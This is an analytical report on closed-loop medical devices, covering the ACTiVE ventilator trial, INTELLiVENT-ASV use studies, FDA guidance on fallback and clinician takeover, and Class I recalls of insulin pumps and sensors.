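The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The median was slightly higher with the closed loop, but an odds ratio below 1 seems to indicate a slightly worse result, as do the survivors' longer time on the ventilator and the marginally higher death rate. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect an average gain of 1.5 days.

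Ventilation quality was better with the closed loop, as measured by how often ventilation fell into zones that the researchers had defined in advance as better or worse for the lungs. The odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high (confidence interval 1.43 to 1.57). The Bottom Line reports that 26.9% of ventilation fell into the worst zone with the closed loop, compared with 45.0% with conventional ventilation. However, these data came from only 13% of the patients, about 156 people. The confidence interval is narrow for so small a group, probably because the analysis used a very large number of breaths from each patient. Its narrowness is therefore little evidence of how well the result applies to the other 87%.

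Severe hypoxemia, severe hypercapnia and rescue treatment, mainly turning patients onto their front, were also less common with the closed loop. None of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The staff also knew which type of ventilation each patient was getting, and this could have affected when they turned someone over. Blood oxygen is harder to influence that way, so the lower rate of severe hypoxemia is the most promising of the three results, but another trial would need to confirm it.

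### Why better settings might not shorten ventilation

The comparison group in ACTiVE received very good care. Staff kept breaths at 6 to 8 mL per kilogram, limited the pressure and checked at least three times a day whether patients could start breathing for themselves. When the trial began, the typical breath in both groups was already about 6.5 mL per kilogram. The closed loop therefore had much less room to improve care than it would in a unit with few staff or no protocol.

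Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT®-ASV®. Su asistente a pie de cama*, a marketing page in Spanish, reproduces the abstract of a small trial by Fot and colleagues (2017), which randomized 40 heart surgery patients to automated weaning or to a written protocol that staff followed by hand. Patients came off the ventilator after 193 minutes with automation and 197 with the protocol, compared with 290 minutes for 102 earlier patients whose doctors had followed no protocol. The earlier patients weren't part of the randomization, so other differences may explain some of the gap. But the result suggests that most of the time saved came from having clear rules, whether or not a machine applied them.

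The ventilator also controls only some of the factors that keep a patient on it. Botta and colleagues list the criteria for removing the tube in ACTiVE, which include being awake and cooperative, an adequate cough and stable circulation. A better breathing pattern does little directly to help a patient meet any of these. Clinicians in both groups also made the final decision. If a patient became ready in the evening and nobody checked until morning, the controller's overnight adjustments could not shorten ventilation.

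Only about a third of the patients were on a ventilator because of respiratory failure. Roughly a quarter had suffered a cardiac arrest and another quarter had a neurological problem, and recovery in these two groups depended largely on the brain. More than a third of all patients died and were scored as having zero ventilator-free days, so any effect on the lungs would have been hard to see in that measure.

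Earlier studies look more favorable to automation. *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power* cites several in which ASV shortened ventilation, and *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013) cites others in which closed-loop modes shortened weaning "in some settings". A 2024 systematic review by Goossen and colleagues, which the Bottom Line summarizes, found closed-loop systems at least as good as intensive care staff at choosing settings, but the studies were too small to show whether patients did better. ACTiVE supports the finding about choosing settings and suggests that any benefit to patients is small or absent where manual care is already good.

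Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2021) saw a similar pattern during the COVID-19 pandemic in 40 patients with severe ARDS at a Swiss hospital. In the first week, ventilation met their standard for protecting the lungs 65% of the time with a closed loop and 38% without. Manual care was probably harder to keep up during the pandemic, which may be why the gap was so large. The researchers assigned patients according to which ventilator was free, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

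### Time in automated mode and reasons for switching

In ACTiVE, patients assigned to closed-loop ventilation spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in that mode. Under the protocol, staff were asked to keep using it but could change the settings at any time if they were worried about safety.

Arnal and colleagues report a similar figure from a French unit where 100 patients used INTELLiVENT-ASV until they came off the ventilator or died. All the controllers ran for 95% of the time, and no patient had to switch to another mode. For the rest of the time, staff turned off one part and kept the other:

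- They turned off the carbon dioxide loop in two patients, whose exhaled reading had drifted so far from the blood level that they developed severe acidosis.
- They turned off oxygen and PEEP control in seven patients because the saturation signal was poor. Five of these patients were in shock.
- They took over PEEP alone in three patients and oxygen alone in one.

Because the switches were separate, an unreliable saturation sensor took away automatic oxygen control without affecting the control of carbon dioxide. One of the researchers worked for Hamilton Medical, and the unit had experience with the mode, so staff in other units might need to intervene more often.

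Routine use in a Japanese hospital went less smoothly. Katayama, Tonai and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive factors for successful INTELLiVENT-ASV® use*, reviewed 189 patients over three years. INTELLiVENT-ASV was the unit's first choice, and doctors were free to change it. They managed 135 patients (71.4%) mainly in this mode, which allowed for interruptions of less than a day. In nine of those, an interruption came from staff who didn't know the mode well enough. The other 54 patients used another mode for longer or never used INTELLiVENT-ASV at all, for these reasons:

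| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| Strong effort to breathe | 10 |
| Patient and ventilator out of step, or very rapid breathing | 9 |
| Condition unsuited to the mode, such as a collapsed lung | 9 |
| Abnormal breathing pattern | 7 |
| Unstable circulation or metabolic acidosis | 5 |
| Severe respiratory failure or acidosis | 4 |
| Limits of the mode's settings | 2 |
| Sensor problems | 2 |
| Other | 6 |

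Sensors caused far fewer problems with these ventilators than with the early insulin pumps. Most of the reasons for using manual control concerned how ill the patients were. The automatic mode worked for 89% of patients with the best blood oxygen and 35% of those with the worst. The sickest patients, whose settings need the most attention, were the most likely to depend on manual control.

The cap on minute volume is part of the reason. At 200%, the 70 kg patient can get at most 14 liters a minute, and some patients with severe acidosis need more. Clinicians who use plain ASV can go up to 300%, according to Hamilton Medical's guide.

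Doctors at the Japanese hospital also used the automation selectively. They automated minute volume in every patient on the mode and oxygen in 85.6%, but PEEP in only 14.4%. Katayama and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that raising PEEP can lower blood pressure, while the controller adjusts it mainly according to oxygen saturation. Doctors may reasonably prefer to weigh the effects on oxygen and blood pressure themselves.

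Some procedures also call for a planned switch out of the automated mode. In its troubleshooting guide *INTELLiVENT-ASV*, Hamilton Medical tells staff to change modes during a bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the airways, because the procedure can distort the measurements that the controller relies on.

### Manual adjustments and workload

Hamilton Medical advertises INTELLiVENT-ASV as a way to reduce the work of intensive care staff. Most of the evidence it cites is counts of manual adjustments. In a randomized trial of 80 patients over 48 hours, Bialais and colleagues (2016) found that the closed loop needed fewer manual adjustments than conventional ventilation, but the total number of adjustments was higher because the software made so many. The closed loop kept breath size and oxygen saturation within their best ranges more often than conventional ventilation did,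 but kept the pressure at the top of the breath within its best range less often.

Fot and colleagues found a larger difference. Only 2 of their 20 patients on automated weaning needed any manual change, compared with a median of 7 changes per patient under the written protocol. The automation saved staff effort, but weaning took equally long in both groups.

Hamilton Medical selected these studies for its marketing page. An earlier report on the same question in ARDS, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* (Bialais, Vignaux and colleagues, 2013), had co-authors from the company. Automating the settings almost guarantees fewer manual changes, so the company's involvement matters less for that result than for the claim that staff have less work.

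As in anesthesia, fewer manual changes don't prove that staff have less work overall. They still have to clean and check the sensors, compare readings with blood samples and answer alarms. The mode also adds alarms for lost signals, oscillating settings and controllers at their limits. Katayama and colleagues, who use the mode as their first choice, acknowledge little evidence that it reduces workload. POSITiVE II is a better test because it counts alarms as well as manual changes, but its patients are recovering from planned heart surgery and usually need a ventilator for only a few hours.

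## Design rules for supervision, fallback and takeover

All the devices described so far hand control back to a person when the automation fails. FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers how manufacturers should design that handover and test whether people can manage it.

### The guidance and the standard behind it

The guidance is not binding. "Should" in an FDA guidance document marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But federal quality rules do require manufacturers to check that a design meets its specifications and its users' needs. A company can reject FDA's advice on how to display a change of mode, but it still has to validate the design for the people who will use it.

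For much of the technical detail, FDA refers to IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing physiological closed-loop controllers. Manufacturers can follow it or an equivalent method. They specify how quickly the controlled variable should respond, how far it may overshoot, how long it may take to settle and how closely it should follow the target. They also analyze disturbances that could upset the loop. Other clauses cover usability, alarms, fallback modes and data recording.

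The standard also discusses the user's mental model of how the device works. FDA wants the instructions to describe the device well enough for users to tell when it is reaching its limits. Otherwise a user may override a correct dose, for example when an insulin pump rightly withholds insulin despite a high glucose reading.

### What FDA asks of a design

Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before automation starts, such as the patient's weight and a usable sensor signal. Exit criteria, as FDA defines them, are the information the device gives the user when automation ends. The user should always be able to see the current mode, and the device should report any change of mode and the reason for it. Showing the mode clearly is harder on a ventilator with separate switches for minute volume, oxygen and PEEP, because "automatic" may describe only some of the settings.

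A fallback mode should not interfere with a person taking over. If it needs the user to respond, the manufacturer should consider how long people take to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. FDA does not specify a response time. In its example, a sensor disconnects and a drug pump continues at a preset level. The screen should then display why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and how to fix the fault. Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave by hand in the meantime. On an insulin pump, this would account for a pen injection that the controller otherwise has no record of.

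FDA suggests limiting the dose, how fast it can change and the total delivered over time, including drug that has not yet taken effect. The device should also warn the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

A controller can mask a patient's decline by increasing treatment, such as oxygen from a ventilator, so the FDA also recommends displaying the amount delivered, with an alarm where necessary.

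The most demanding recommendation is that if the instructions rely on a person to notice a danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. FDA warns that simulated tests may miss errors that people make only in real use, and it wants clinical studies to record what users do when faults occur. Test participants should also get the same training as ordinary users. The Brussels anesthesia trial would be weak evidence by this standard because experts on the system supervised the loops.

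Devices should also log mode changes, user inputs and clinicians' interventions. These logs could supply the override counts missing from most of the anesthesia trials.

### Manufacturers' comments and machine learning

FDA published draft guidance on physiologic closed-loop control (PCLC) devices in December 2021, and 17 comments were available by the following March (Eglovitch, 2022, *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices*). Becton, Dickinson and Company asked FDA to cover systems that control body temperature. GE Healthcare asked for a set format for analyzing the risks of use and for sensor drift to be added to the list of hazards. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the final version added temperature systems, drift and sensor failure. The final version has no set format for the risk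 analysis.

A wording change in FDA's final guidance affects who has control after a sensor fails. Medtronic had suggested letting the device switch to a backup sensor or to "state estimation", in which software estimates the patient's condition without the missing measurement. The final text instead mentions backup sensors or fallback modes. State estimation would let the controller keep dosing from a calculated value, while a fallback mode ends automation. FDA doesn't explain the change, and because the guidance isn't binding, a manufacturer could still propose state estimation.

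Medtronic also asked FDA to note in its definition that a ventilator's pressure and volume are not physiological variables, but FDA did not add the note. Von Platen and colleagues put control of airway pressure in an intermediate group, because the patient's lungs affect the pressure but the controller still regulates the machine.

FDA says that the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency. The guidance does list what an application should include about how the company built the controller: the type of model, how the company trained it and divided the data between training and testing, and whether the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. The advice on modes, limits and takeover applies to both learned and conventional controllers.

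### Evidence for the four human hazards

FDA names four ways in which automation can make its users worse supervisors. The guidance defines them but cites no experiments.

Automation bias is the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. Testing for it requires giving users wrong information and seeing whether they notice. The closest example is the Czech breakfast app, whose users accepted every recommendation, but the app was not a closed loop and its advice was nearly always good. The hazard is therefore inferred for closed-loop devices.

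Complacency means trusting a device enough to watch it less often or less carefully. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response for Evaluating Automated Fluid Resuscitation Systems* mentions concern that caregivers may feel a "false sense of security", but does not test it. Young people entered slightly fewer meals on the 780G's most aggressive settings, and anesthesiologists made fewer manual dose changes with CONCERT-CL, but neither result shows how closely they watched the device. Complacency is therefore also an inference, though a plausible one.

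Users lose situational awareness when they know less about the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. The published record of manual corrections on top of automatic insulin fits this description, but it covers one person, who may have known about the automatic insulin and misjudged it.

The evidence is best for skill degradation, the loss of ability when automation always makes the decisions. Some users of the Cambridge fully closed loop had trouble going back to manual boluses and carbohydrate counting. But this comes from interviews with 23 people whose skills were not tested before and after, and they may have lost the habit of calculating doses rather than the ability. The anesthesia and ventilator trials measured patients but did not measure staff skills, so this hazard is also inferred for clinicians.

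The FDA recommends practice sessions in which trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency. This seems worthwhile even though the evidence for it is thin, because supervisors need to practice takeover anyway.

### One takeover in three settings

Suppose the person in the earlier insulin examples loses the sensor signal at 3 a.m. The pump sounds an alarm and returns to the programmed basal rate. A safe takeover then goes like this:

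1. The user wakes, reads the alarm and sees that automation has stopped.
2. A fingerstick gives a glucose of 212 mg/dL.
3. The pump lists 1.6 units of insulin on board, mostly from automatic doses during the night.
4. Bringing glucose down to 110 mg/dL takes 3.0 units at 34 mg/dL per unit. Subtracting the insulin on board leaves 1.4.
5. The user gives 1.4 units and plans another fingerstick, because no sensor will warn of a low.

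Someone who skips the third step would give 3.0 units and could end up at about 56 mg/dL. The fingerstick reading of 212 mg/dL also doesn't show whether glucose is rising or falling.

If glucose had been 80 mg/dL and falling, the controller would probably have been withholding insulin. The fallback would restart basal delivery, and each hour of it would eventually lower glucose by about 35 mg/dL. This fallback is fairly safe for a sleeper with high glucose but risky for one whose glucose is already low.

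If the forehead electrode comes loose 45 seconds into the earlier propofol example and the pump holds its last setting, the target concentration stays at 3.80 µg/mL, 27% above the level before the surgeon's cut. The anesthesiologist would check blood pressure, heart rate and the stage of surgery, and then choose a concentration.

In intensive care, a poor oxygen signal may mean that the sensor clip has slipped or that the patient's circulation is failing. The nurse has to find out which before trusting the ventilator's last setting.

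| | Home | Operating room | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Usually hours if basal insulin continues, less if glucose is already low | Minutes | Minutes if the patient is getting worse |
| Replacement measurement | Fingerstick | Blood pressure, heart rate, the patient's movements unless paralyzed | Examination, new sensor, blood sample |
| What the person must choose | Insulin dose | Propofol concentration or rate | Oxygen and breathing support |
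| Main cause of delay | The user is asleep | The anesthesiologist is busy with another task | The nurse is with another patient |

These times are estimates from how fast each treatment acts, not measurements of how fast people respond. Supervisors at home have the most time to respond but are the least reliable.

In its comments on the draft, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) similarly argued that the operating room is a particularly safe place for closed-loop devices because an anesthesia provider is always there. The argument is sound on speed, since a trained person can respond within seconds. But someone can be present without paying attention, so the concern about complacency remains. The argument would also no longer apply if one anesthetist supervised several operations from a control room.

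ASA also suggested grouping devices by how robust their sensors are and how easily people can observe what the system is doing. This would help distinguish a machine that measures exhaled anesthetic from a loop that depends on the bispectral index. The final guidance does not group devices this way.

### Regulatory classes and interoperable insulin systems

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). The guidance doesn't assign closed-loop devices to a class. Et Control and SEDASYS both needed premarket approval, the route for Class III devices. FDA can also attach conditions to an individual product, as it did with SEDASYS.

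Many insulin systems are Class II devices made of parts that FDA clears separately. FDA (2025) classified the Tandem Mobi as an "alternate controller enabled infusion pump", a Class II device that can take dosing commands from separate control software. That software has its own Class II category, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, and compatible sensors have another.

Unlike the 2023 guidance, the rules for these categories are legally binding. They include special controls, which every device in the category must meet. Under the pump rule, for example, the manufacturer has to keep treatment safe when the pump loses contact with its controller, such as by having the pump return to a preset rate.

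Separate clearance lets patients combine products from different companies, but then no single company controls the whole loop. The guidance advises manufacturers to watch for recalls and changes affecting other companies' parts.

### What recalls of insulin systems reveal about takeover

Recall classes run the other way from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind. FDA gave that classification to all of these recalls:

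| Product and start of recall | Fault | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| t:connect phone app, March 2024 | Drains the pump's battery | 224 injuries |
| MiniMed 600 and 700 series, July 2024 | Battery warnings come too late | 170 reports of glucose above 400 mg/dL, 11 of ketoacidosis |
| Control-IQ+, February 2025 | Misreads the glucose trend | Not stated |
| t:slim X2, July 2025 | Speaker fault stops insulin | 59 injuries |
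| Tandem Mobi, October 2025 | False motor fault stops insulin | 4 serious injuries |
| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, November 2025 | Readings too low | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
| Omnipod 5, March 2026 | Leak inside the Pod | 476 serious injuries |
| Omnipod, May 2026 | Leak just above the skin | 24 serious injuries |
| Tandem Mobi, announced November 2026 | False blockage alarms stop insulin | 1,248 serious injuries |

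The counts are not rates, because the number of users and the reporting period differ. Many of the faults could also harm someone using a pump without automation.

Users can't take over if they don't know they need to. *FDA's Insulin Pump Recall* notice on the March 2026 leak warns that the Pod may give no alarm. If enough insulin leaks to short the circuits, the Pod stops and sounds an alarm. Otherwise, the user may get an alert that automatic delivery has reached its limit. *FDA's Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump (2026)* explains that this alert responds to prolonged high glucose and maximum delivery, not to the leak itself. The user still has to work out the cause, and another bolus through the same Pod may also leak.

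Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin with the later fault, according to *FDA's Insulin Pump Recall* notice of July 2026. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that the action covered about 7 million Pods, but roughly 60% were already used or expired, so the warning came too late to prevent the use of most of them.

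The Tandem Mobi's false blockage alarms are a clear example of a fallback that depends on a quick response. The pump suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, according to an FDA announcement reported by Newsroom America (2026). Someone with a basal rate of 1.04 units an hour who sleeps through an alarm for eight hours would miss about 8 units.

Two other recalls involved parts that alert the user. *FDA's Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the t:slim X2 describes faulty speaker wiring that shuts down the pump. Tandem advised users to turn on phone notifications and planned an update with persistent vibration alerts. On the Mobi, software could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor and shut down the pump. *FDA's Insulin Pump Correction* notice for that pump explains that this also cut off the sensor and the phone app, so users lost their insulin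 and their glucose readings together. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports more than 17,700 affected pumps. Continuing basal insulin while sounding the speaker would probably have been a safer fallback than stopping everything, although a pump that can't alert its user is unsafe.

Battery faults reduce the time available for takeover. MiniMed pumps could have less time left after a battery warning than the manual led users to expect, so *FDA's Insulin Pump Recall* notice from 2024 tells users to change the battery at the first alert. *FDA's Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* notice describes a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, and the extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery.

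In early 2025, Tandem had to ask users to take over because of a software fault in the controller. *FDA's Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology (2025)* describes software that misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, so it could deliver too much or too little insulin. Tandem phoned affected customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+, which left the pump running on their programmed settings. The record covers only 85 Mobi pumps, and phoning every user would be much harder if a fault affected a million devices.

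The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall is the only one in the table with reported deaths. *FDA's Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice warns that falsely low readings may lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin. It doesn't report how many of those harmed were using automated delivery. In a closed loop, the same error could make the controller withhold insulin, and a believable false reading carries no obvious sign that would trigger the software to stop automating. FDA advises using a blood glucose meter when readings don't match symptoms or expectations, so the user has to suspect the sensor before anyone can take over.
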